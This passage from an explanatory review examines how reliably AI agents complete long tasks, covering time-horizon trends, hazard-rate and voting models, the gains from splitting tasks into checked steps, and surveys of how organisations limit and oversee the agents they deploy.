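| METR, January 2026 | 228 | 131 days since 2023, before correction | 4.9 hours, after correction |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Longer and harder tasks added | About 3.6 months | 27 hours |

The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. The estimated speedup depends on when the trend line starts. METR's January release also gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 alone, which is shorter than the November figure. Horizons have fairly clearly grown faster since 2023 than before, but it is harder to tell whether growth was still accelerating during 2026.

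The January release also included a small test of how much the surrounding software matters. METR was moving from its own testing system to one from the UK AI Security Institute, and it ran five models on the original tasks under both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Under either system, Opus 4.5's horizon was at least 30 times as long as GPT-4o's, which suggests that most of the growth in METR's figures came from the models. Both systems ran agents in general-purpose loops, so the test provides little evidence about scaffolds built for one particular job.

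### The trend is firmer than any single horizon

The corrected confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because most of the error affects all models similarly. If METR chose tasks that were too easy, every model's horizon would be too long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would hardly change.

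ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), supports this. ErnestScribbler questioned the human timings, which METR treats as exact even though some rest on a few attempts and others on estimates. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Allowing for uncertainty in the human timings widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If all the timings were off in the same direction by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%, presumably because when someone gives up after six hours, it suggests the task takes longer than that. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

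ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares how long the 228 tasks took people with how hard they were for AI, estimated from which of 26 models solved each one. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A model could therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

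The leading agents had passed that stretch by the end of 2024, so it has little effect on the growth measured since then. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' underlying ability, and after rescaling, their points lay almost exactly on METR's. But they warn that longer tasks could include another flat or steep stretch, and no one can know until someone builds those tasks.

### A half-life for agents

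*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple way to calculate an agent's horizon at any success rate from its 50% horizon. The method comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines keep running. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far. Ord assumes that an agent's hazard rate is constant, so the agent is as likely to fail in the sixtieth minute of a task, if it gets that far, as in the first. Minutes are again measured in human working time.

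This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. The success rate falls by half with each additional h of task length, as a radioactive sample does with each half-life:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an 80% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 64% chance of finishing a two-hour one. Ord found that this exponential curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

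The length of task an agent can complete falls sharply as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calculated that, at the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

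People did not fit the pattern. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. At a constant hazard rate, it would have dropped to 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it, so the gap is larger than the paper suggests. Ord suggested that people may be better at going back to repair a failed subtask, or that the human curve may look too good because it pools people of different abilities.

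### A hazard rate that seems to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the hazard rate to change. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis, adds one number to Ord's model:

chance of success = exp(−(λt)^κ)

The scale, λ, raises or lowers the hazard rate at every task length. The shape, κ, determines how the hazard rate changes with length. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula becomes Ord's. The rate rises with length if κ is above 1, as it does for car parts that wear out, and falls if κ is below 1, as it does for newborn babies, whose risk of death drops after the first weeks. With κ at 0.6, each doubling of length lowers the hazard rate by about 24%.

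Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for most of the recent models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had much lower values of λ, and in a February update the λ values of the newest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, were close to the human value. But κ had no clear relationship with capability. Better models had a lower hazard curve overall, but its shape was much the same.

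Ord accepted the correction within weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated 4 February 2026, he noted that a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well, so a better fit alone would have proved little. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He was puzzled by Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% horizon, as a more human κ would produce, yet had an estimated κ like that of other agents. He suspected this mismatch was noise.

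Two other analyses of METR's data suggest that the shape has stayed the same. Nguyen and Fithian compared a logistic model in which each AI had its own slope with one in which all AIs shared a single slope. The shared-slope model predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. Hilton, in a post discussed below, calculated slopes for 14 models, which showed no trend from GPT-3 (0.94) through the original GPT-4 (0.81) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.01).

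Hamilton concludes that training agents to reduce their hazard rate over time, as people seem to, may be the way to make them reliable, since better models already bring a lower λ. The evidence for this is thin. An agent that repairs the same share of its mistakes at every stage of a task has a lower hazard rate throughout, which would lower λ without changing κ. The flat κ is therefore compatible with large gains in error repair, like those between GPT-4 and o1.

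Careless mistakes on very short tasks may also explain the low human figure. In the original study, professionals failed 13 of 249 timed attempts (about 5%) at tasks lasting 30 seconds or less, presumably because they misread a question or clicked the wrong answer. Anyone who fails one trivial task in 20 and still finishes a fair share of day-long projects will have a low κ, regardless of what happens in the middle of those projects.

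### Nine minutes or thirty seconds

Under the Weibull formula, the horizon at a success rate s is

H_s = H_50 × (ln(1/s) / ln 2)^(1/κ)

For 99% success, the fraction in brackets is 0.01005 / 0.693, or 0.0145. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and κ is 1, its 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 10 hours, or about 9 minutes. If κ is 0.6, raising the fraction to the power 1.67 gives 0.00086, so the 99% horizon is about 30 seconds.

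| Curve, for a 10-hour 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 74 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 30 seconds |
| METR's logistic, β = 1 | 2.5 hours | 67 minutes | 6 minutes |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.8 | 1.8 hours | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |

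The task lengths the two curves give differ by a factor of about two at an 80% success rate, and by a factor of 17 at 99%. The curves also diverge on very long tasks, where a lower κ means a higher success rate. On a 100-hour task, the same agent would succeed about 6% of the time with κ at 0.6, but only 0.1% of the time with a constant hazard rate.

The choice of curve affects how long an employer would have to wait for agents to go from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of a given length. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the curve's shape stayed fixed, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by six doublings (22 months) with κ at 1, or ten doublings (about three years) with κ at 0.6.

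METR's results don't settle which curve is right. Hamilton compared how well the Weibull and logistic curves fitted each of 14 models, and each curve fitted better for seven. A pooled analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. He says that on Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. In the table, the 99% horizon with κ at 0.6 is between about a quarter and a twelfth of the logistic ones. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where the data are most informative.

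Hamilton thinks telling the two curves apart near 99% could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, compared with METR's 228, because failures are so rare at that level. Even on a single task, an agent would have to succeed 299 times in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is at least 99%. Six successes in six attempts would show only that its success rate is at least 61%.

METR's other reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon are that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If 1% of tasks are impossible as written, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. Broken tasks are a realistic worry. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the instructions were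 confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. That may well be right about the pace, but it doesn't establish how long the 99% horizon is now. For an employer deciding what to hand over today, a horizon of 9 minutes is very different from one of 30 seconds.

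### Comparing tasks, not moments

This vocabulary comes from studies that follow the same patients or machines over time and record when each one fails. METR's results include only whether each run succeeded or failed, not when it went wrong. The time axis compares tasks of different lengths, so a κ below 1 means only that success rates drop more slowly from short tasks to long ones than a constant hazard rate would predict. It doesn't necessarily mean that any agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

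The pattern could come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper, before Hamilton's analysis. As in the earlier example with two error rates, nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the easy ones, so the hazard rate would appear to fall even if it were constant within every run.

Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon on every run and another third on none. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six runs at a task would have had the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. All of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if only chance and task length mattered.

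A mixture can even reproduce METR's curve exactly. If the hazard rates of different tasks follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few high ones, the average success rate at length t works out as

1 / (1 + t/h)

which is METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1. Someone looking only at the average could not tell a constant hazard rate on varied tasks from a falling hazard rate on identical ones.

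Experiments that measure errors within a run tend to show the opposite. In the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, the models became less accurate as the run went on, and in Serval's ledger the model made more mistakes about repeated codes in the second half. The hazard rate can rise within each run even when κ is below 1 across tasks, if the tasks vary enough.

A mixture of easier and harder tasks would also explain why κ has hardly changed, because the spread in difficulty depends largely on the test, which is the same for every model. Human results would have a lower κ because they pool many people as well as many tasks. A mixture seems the most likely explanation for most of the effect, though METR's pass-or-fail data can't rule out a real fall in the hazard rate. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to record when the decisive mistake happened in each run, or lengthen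 the same task in stages.

### When one hard part decides

Ord's model assumes that a longer task is harder because it contains more places to fail. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton suggests that a longer task is also more likely to contain one especially hard part, and that this part may determine whether the agent succeeds.

Hilton's version works like a lottery. The task draws as many random numbers as its length, the model draws as many as its ability, and the model succeeds if it holds the highest number of all. Since every draw is equally likely to be the highest, the chance of success is

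n_M / (n_M + n_T)

where n_M is the model's number of draws and n_T the task's. Statisticians know this as a Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings rest on a close relative of it. A model with twice as many draws as the task succeeds two-thirds of the time.

The formula is METR's logistic curve with a slope (β) of 1, so Hilton has a reason for the curve's shape, whereas METR chose one that fitted. The measured slopes ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5, with most a little below 1. Hilton attributes the shortfall to imprecise human timings, which would flatten the curve. The slope for people was 0.56.

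Hilton thinks neither model is complete. Constant hazard leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and the lottery leaves out failures on any part but the hardest. Ord, replying to the post, proposed a gauntlet in which the agent must pass every subtask but the subtasks differ in difficulty. His own model would be the special case in which all the subtasks are equally hard, and Hilton's would be the case in which success depends only on the hardest one. Ord described constant hazard as a first approximation and expected another model to beat it.

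The two models lead to different advice about narrowing a task. If the hazard rate is constant, removing any hour from a ten-hour job helps the agent equally. If success depends on the hardest part, removing nine easy hours may barely help, while giving one hard half-hour to a person may be enough for the agent to complete the rest. For the refund agent, the hardest part might be working out which of two similar shirts the customer means. Cutting the greeting and the closing summary would shorten the task without making that easier.

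### How much a shorter task or a longer horizon buys

In the Weibull formula, task length and λ appear only as the product λt, so halving a task's length has the same effect on the success rate as doubling the model's horizon, just as it did with a constant hazard rate. When failures are rare, the failure rate is roughly (λt)^κ. With κ at 0.6, either change removes only about a third of the failures, compared with half under a constant hazard rate. Cutting failures to a tenth would require a 46-fold reduction in task length or a model with a horizon 46 times as long.

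If the low κ comes from a mixture of tasks, those discouraging figures apply to an employer who picks jobs by length alone. Many short jobs are hard for other reasons, so a rule such as "nothing over an hour" still admits many jobs that agents fail. An employer who shortens one particular job can expect a larger improvement. If the hazard rate on that job is constant, halving its length removes about half of the failures, provided that someone else completes the rest of the job correctly.

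For the same reason, testing an agent on the employer's own tasks is better than estimating its reliability from a general curve. The curve for a ten-hour agent doesn't show whether the agent will nearly always complete a given 20-minute job or nearly always fail it. A few trial runs are usually enough to find out, but it takes hundreds to show that the agent will be right 99 times out of 100.

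## Splitting a task into small checked steps

An employer who can't shorten a job can still split it into steps. Under the constant-error formula, splitting alone doesn't change the chance of success, but checking each step before starting the next can raise it greatly. In the most extreme demonstration so far, a small, cheap model made more than a million dependent moves without a mistake.

### One move per call

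*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. The paper reports that leading models that try to write out the whole solution usually manage five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, before their success rate drops to zero.

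MAKER repeats the same four actions for every move:

1. It sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asks for one move and the position that results.
2. It throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts identical replies as votes for the same answer, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
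4. It records the winning move and starts a new call with the winning position.

Each call carries over only the last move and the position from earlier calls, so old mistakes can't mislead the model as they did in the running-sum test. Cutting the history made Mittal's agents decline faster, but in this puzzle only the position and the last move matter.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, and that all the wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of replies that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Now swap every right reply for a wrong one and every wrong reply for a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and it is less likely than the original by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. Since the factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, it also gives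 the overall odds that the right answer wins. In terms of probability,

chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, the odds that a single reply is right are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds for each step to 99^3, or about 970,000 to 1. Over a million steps, that leaves about one expected error, and the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time. Raising the required lead to four votes increases the odds for each step to about 96 million to 1, and the task succeeds 99% of the time.

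The right answer's lead over the wrong one grows by an average of 2p − 1 votes per reply, so settling a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The table applies both formulas to a million-step task that should succeed at least 95% of the time.

| Chance that one reply is wrong | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
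| 40% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or more | No lead is enough | – |

If a model is already right 99% of the time, cutting its errors tenfold reduces the number of votes needed by only a quarter, so a cheaper model that makes more errors can be the better buy. But whether the method is affordable with a model that is wrong 40% of the time depends on improving its accuracy.

Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. At a 1% error rate, a million steps need a lead of four and a billion need a lead of six. The total cost therefore grows as s × ln(s). The votes on a step can run in parallel, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

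Putting several steps in each call raises the cost, because two replies match only if they agree on every step. With b steps per call and per-step accuracy p, the cost per step rises by a factor of 1/p^(b−1), which grows exponentially with b. Meyerson and colleagues conclude that splitting should go as far as possible. At 99% accuracy, however, the increase is small for short calls. Ten steps per call would cost about 9% more than one, 100 would cost about twice as much, and 1,000 would cost about 17,000 times as much. By this formula, a call can contain several steps if it is short enough that the model usually gets all of them right.

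### A million moves without a mistake

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of single moves. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b had the lowest projected cost, but the service that ran it was less reliable than OpenAI's. They therefore used the cheapest proprietary model, gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. Its error rate hardly changed as they added disks, as the formula requires. They aimed for a 95% chance of success, which required a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

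The researchers discarded long or badly formatted replies. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones, but so few were that long that removing them barely changed average accuracy. Discarding replies still mattered because the errors were concentrated in particular steps, where voting is weakest. When the researchers allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two they would expect by chance.

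Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other step. The wrong replies all proposed the same illegal move, which came from reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. But they gave the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes between two answers and made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

Meyerson and colleagues offer this approach as a way to solve very large problems "instead of relying on continual improvement of current LLMs". They are right about this puzzle. They calculate that the whole run would have cost more with reasoning models that have higher prices per token than with gpt-4.1-mini, even if the reasoning models had never made a mistake. Whether the claim extends to other work depends on what the puzzle provided.

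### What the puzzle provided

The model never had to plan, because every prompt contained the strategy: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could follow the same rule. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave finding the plan to later work.

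In a smaller experiment, gpt-4.1-mini had to multiply large numbers and also decide how to split each problem, with votes on both the split and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that a model can find its own steps, although multiplication has a textbook method and a single right answer.

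The replies were also easy to compare, because correct moves for the same step in the Towers of Hanoi are identical. Good emails to a customer almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two replies mean the same thing, but that model would make its own mistakes, and the formula has no term for them.

The hardest condition to verify is that the right answer must be the most likely one on every step. If a model is right 40% of the time on some step and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring an answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of getting that step right to 23%. Requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

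In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, where two rows of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They too supplied the strategy and asked for one move per call. They used the same voting rule with a lead of three, but did not discard suspicious replies. The results below are for OpenAI's o4-mini, over 50 runs at each size.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
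|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Nearly the same method that completed a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi could not complete 195 moves of Checkers Jumping. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. On those steps, o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new position, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

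The researchers' remedy, LEAD, splits the task less finely. When the single-move replies disagree, the software asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made and holds the vote among the rest. With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started from that position, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

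With 13 pieces, the extra context raised LEAD's token use to about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. More context can also help without any voting. On larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves in each call than when it was limited to one.

A better model also raised the limit. Steps with error rates above 50% appeared at 12 pieces for o4-mini and at 15 for GPT-5.2. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so a vote among several models might get past some of them. Pushkin and Abbé also suspect that numbering the pieces would remove many of the errors. If so, part of the problem is how the prompt presents the board, and changing the prompt would be cheaper than adding votes or using a better model.

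### Which real tasks qualify

*The Six Sigma Agent*, published in January 2026, applies the idea to business software. It explicitly assumes that errors are independent, that the model errs less than half the time on each small action, and that wrong answers rarely agree with each other. If the model errs more often than that on an action, the paper recommends splitting the action further or giving it to a more capable model, so a better model is the fallback for actions that can't be split further.

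The theoretical paper *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (June 2026) treats MAKER as an example of a general design in which small claims support one another, but calls the match "structural rather than mechanism-level". Its theorems concern checks that establish whether an answer is right, while MAKER's voting only establishes which answer the model gives most often. Neither paper replicates the million-move run, and the closest experimental test, on checkers, found a limit.

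The steps in the refund agent's job meet these conditions to different degrees. Adding up the refund and confirming that an order has arrived meet all of them, but ordinary code can do both without any votes. Sorting a customer's message into one of five categories is a better candidate for voting because the step is known, the answers are easy to compare, and the work needs a language model. Reading the date and total from a scanned invoice is similar.

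Voting is a poor way to work out which of two similar shirts a customer means. If the conversation doesn't contain the answer, every vote may go to the same wrong shirt, and only asking the customer will help. Negotiations and research projects are also poor candidates for splitting into small checked steps, because nobody can list the steps before the work starts.

Much of programming also fails that condition, but it often has test suites, which work better than a vote because they can reject a wrong answer even when the model gives that answer most of the time. Voting reduced the agent's chances on the step that the model gets right on 40% of tries. If a reliable test rejects each failure and the tries are independent, the agent has a 92% chance of passing that step within five tries.

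### Splitting without a check

The Weibull curve shows what splitting does on its own. If a whole task succeeds with probability S and someone cuts it into m equal pieces, each with a fresh start and no check, then

chance that all m pieces succeed = S^(m^(1−κ))

Each of the m pieces has an exponent of (λt/m)^κ, so whether splitting helps depends only on κ. If κ is below 1, an agent is most likely to fail at the start of a task, and splitting creates more starts. Splitting a task with a 50% success rate into four pieces lowers the rate to 30% if κ is 0.6, leaves it at 50% if κ is 1, and raises it to 71% if κ is 1.5.

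Ord estimates κ for agents at about 0.6. If that held within each task, splitting a task without checking the steps would lower its success rate. But this estimate may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, unchecked splitting doesn't change the success rate.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that if all tasks share one hazard curve and differ only in how much their difficulty scales it, a fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with any within-task κ of 0.6 or higher. The 30% is therefore the worst case in that model, and the true figure could be well above 50%.

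Zhao then measured how a task's length affects accuracy on its early steps. The model had to calculate a chain of numbers, multiplying each result by one given number and adding another. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, did 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to step 96 than when it ended at step 48.

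In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, most of the increase in errors came just before step 24, where the shorter task ended. The error rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task stopped at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for the largest part of the increase.

In the original experiment, the second half of the 48-step chain went much worse than the first. Runs completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points less often than they would have if the second 24 had gone as well as the first, so their success rate was 22% or less. Splitting the chain into two calls of 24 steps, without any checking, would raise the success rate to about 76%, if the second half is as easy as the first when it has its own call.

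*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models make substantially more errors when several independent tasks are in one prompt, although they can solve each one reliably by itself. It proposes that models have an implicit budget for reasoning. As tasks are added, the model shortens its reasoning on each by the same factor, and the tasks that need long reasoning fail first.

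The effect appears in open-weight models and in Claude Opus 5, a leading 2026 model, so better models have not eliminated it. Tasks that need little reasoning can still safely share a call. Grouping tasks by how much reasoning they need cut token use by 43% in mathematics and language problems without reducing accuracy.

These experiments used arithmetic and short problems without tools, so they don't give a value of κ for an agent that handles refunds. But they show that a fresh start can make the same steps easier, which the pessimistic interpretation of κ rules out.

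### What the check adds

Checking each step lets an agent redo one step without redoing the rest. The table compares four ways to do a task that has a 50% chance of success in one attempt, assuming that the check is never wrong and that a second attempt is independent of the first.

| κ within the task | Four pieces, no check | Whole task, one retry | Four checked pieces, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
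| 0.6 | 30% | 75% | 75.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 75% | 97% |

If κ is 0.6, checking each piece gives about the same success rate as checking the finished task and starting again if it fails, but it takes less work. Retrying the whole task takes an average of 1.5 times the work of a single attempt, while retrying pieces takes about 1.14 times, because a failure wastes only a quarter of the task.

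When κ is 1 or more, retrying checked pieces separately also succeeds more often than retrying the whole task. A retry of the whole task succeeds only if every piece goes right in the same run, while separate retries can combine a good first attempt at one piece with a good second attempt at another. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows this for a task with two parts and notes that any solver with independent random errors would have the same gap. If each part succeeds 71% of the time, two tries at the whole task give a 75% chance of success, and two tries at each part give 84%.

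All these gains shrink if the check misses mistakes. Suppose it catches only 80% of failures. With κ at 1, four checked pieces succeed 81% of the time, compared with 70% for a retry of the whole task. With κ at 0.6, the pieces succeed only 64% of the time, which is worse than retrying the whole task. The gains also shrink if the agent fails the same piece every time.

Checking is therefore the more dependable of the two benefits. It raises the success rate at any value of κ, provided that the agent can sometimes complete the piece and the check can detect when it has. Splitting makes checks more useful because they catch failures early, and it may also make each piece easier for the model. That second effect was large in Zhao's chains and could be negative elsewhere. Anyone planning to split a real job would have to measure it, since κ from a general benchmark doesn't show whether splitting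 would make the pieces easier or harder.

### A gain inferred from decay curves

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) makes the broadest claim for decomposition. The study tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing that would take a human anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model tried each task three times under each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

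With the simpler scaffold, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The size of the drop varied widely with the kind of work. On a score that gives partial credit, programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44, but document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some documents that would take a person most of an hour to process needed only four to eight tool calls.

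The models' ranking also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 95%, but came fourth on the longest, at 67%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B performed about equally on short tasks, at 75% and 76%, but on the longest Llama succeeded 55% of the time and Qwen3 34%, a gap that a test of short tasks would not have revealed. The best model for a whole job may therefore not be the best one for the pieces it is split into.

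The second scaffold let the agent save notes to a notepad, and the software put all of them into the prompt at every turn. On tasks of more than half an hour, the notepad didn't raise any model's partial-credit score. Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse off and four as unaffected, though models that lost 0.03 appear in both groups. The drop was clearer for Kimi K2.5, which lost 0.14, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which lost 0.13. The notepad probably hurt because writing notes used up steps and the accumulated notes filled the context. This result shows that extra structure around a model can do harm, but it concerns one simple design and is weak evidence about better ones.

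Khanal and colleagues call decomposition the "highest-leverage reliability intervention", but no run in their study split a long task into pieces. They estimated the potential gain from splitting by subtracting each model's success rate on the longest tasks from its rate on the shortest. The difference is 13 percentage points for DeepSeek V3 (92.9% minus 79.8%) and about 41 for Qwen3 30B.

The subtraction treats a chain of short tasks as a single short task. The chain succeeds only if every piece does, and the study assumes the pieces are independent, so their success rates multiply. At 92.9% per piece, DeepSeek V3 would complete a chain of four 74% of the time, which is worse than the 79.8% it achieved without splitting. Two hours of work would take 24 five-minute pieces, and the model would complete all of them 17% of the time.

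A perfect check with one retry per piece would raise that 17% to 89%, above the rate for the undivided task. For Qwen3 30B, the same check and retry would give 23%, below the 34% it scored without splitting. These figures are rough because pieces of a real task may be easier or harder than the study's short tasks. But they suggest that the weaker model, which should gain more according to the study, might gain nothing from splitting until it makes fewer mistakes on each piece.

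## How organisations limit the agents they deploy

Splitting a job into checked steps takes a lot of preparation, and many companies take the simpler approach of giving the agent a small job and having a person review the result. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

Limits like this can make an agent more dependable straight away, without a new model. They also take staff time and exclude work the agent would have done correctly. If companies relax them as models improve, that suggests they set the limits mainly because the models were inaccurate.

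### Ten steps, then a person

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had an agent in production or in a pilot, and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so the step counts cover only 60 systems, 47% of which took fewer than five steps.

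Most of the agents did one part of somebody's job. One prepared requests for insurance approval for clinicians, another helped sales staff with customer care, and a third helped software engineers sort incidents. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the developers had set the order of the work in advance, which makes these systems closer to workflows than to agents as Anthropic's guide defines them. The insurance system always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. The model decided only how to carry out each step. One team let its agent explore freely, but only in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and the agent's changes had to pass automated tests before they reached the real system.

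Organisations also restricted what their agents could access and change. One agent that investigated faults had read-only access to live systems, so it wrote a bug report and an engineer decided what to change. Some teams connected the agent to the company's systems through a layer of software that exposed only a few approved operations. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it.

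People usually approved the output. About half of the agents (52%) served the company's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Teams said they started with employees because mistakes there are less serious and an expert is nearby. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agent's work, 74% relied on people, 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some answers, typically those where the judge's confidence was lowest and a random sample of the rest.

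These percentages are rough. The 68% comes from 60 systems, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 56% to 80%. Pan and colleagues also found many of their respondents through their own networks and events. They offer the study as evidence of how teams work and warn against treating its numbers as fixed rates.

### What Claude's users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of use instead of survey answers. The records cover 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's models, and sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

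About 80% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and when Anthropic checked them, it found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when none was involved. But people may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see them. The sample leans towards agents that make many calls, and nearly half of it is software engineering.

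Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

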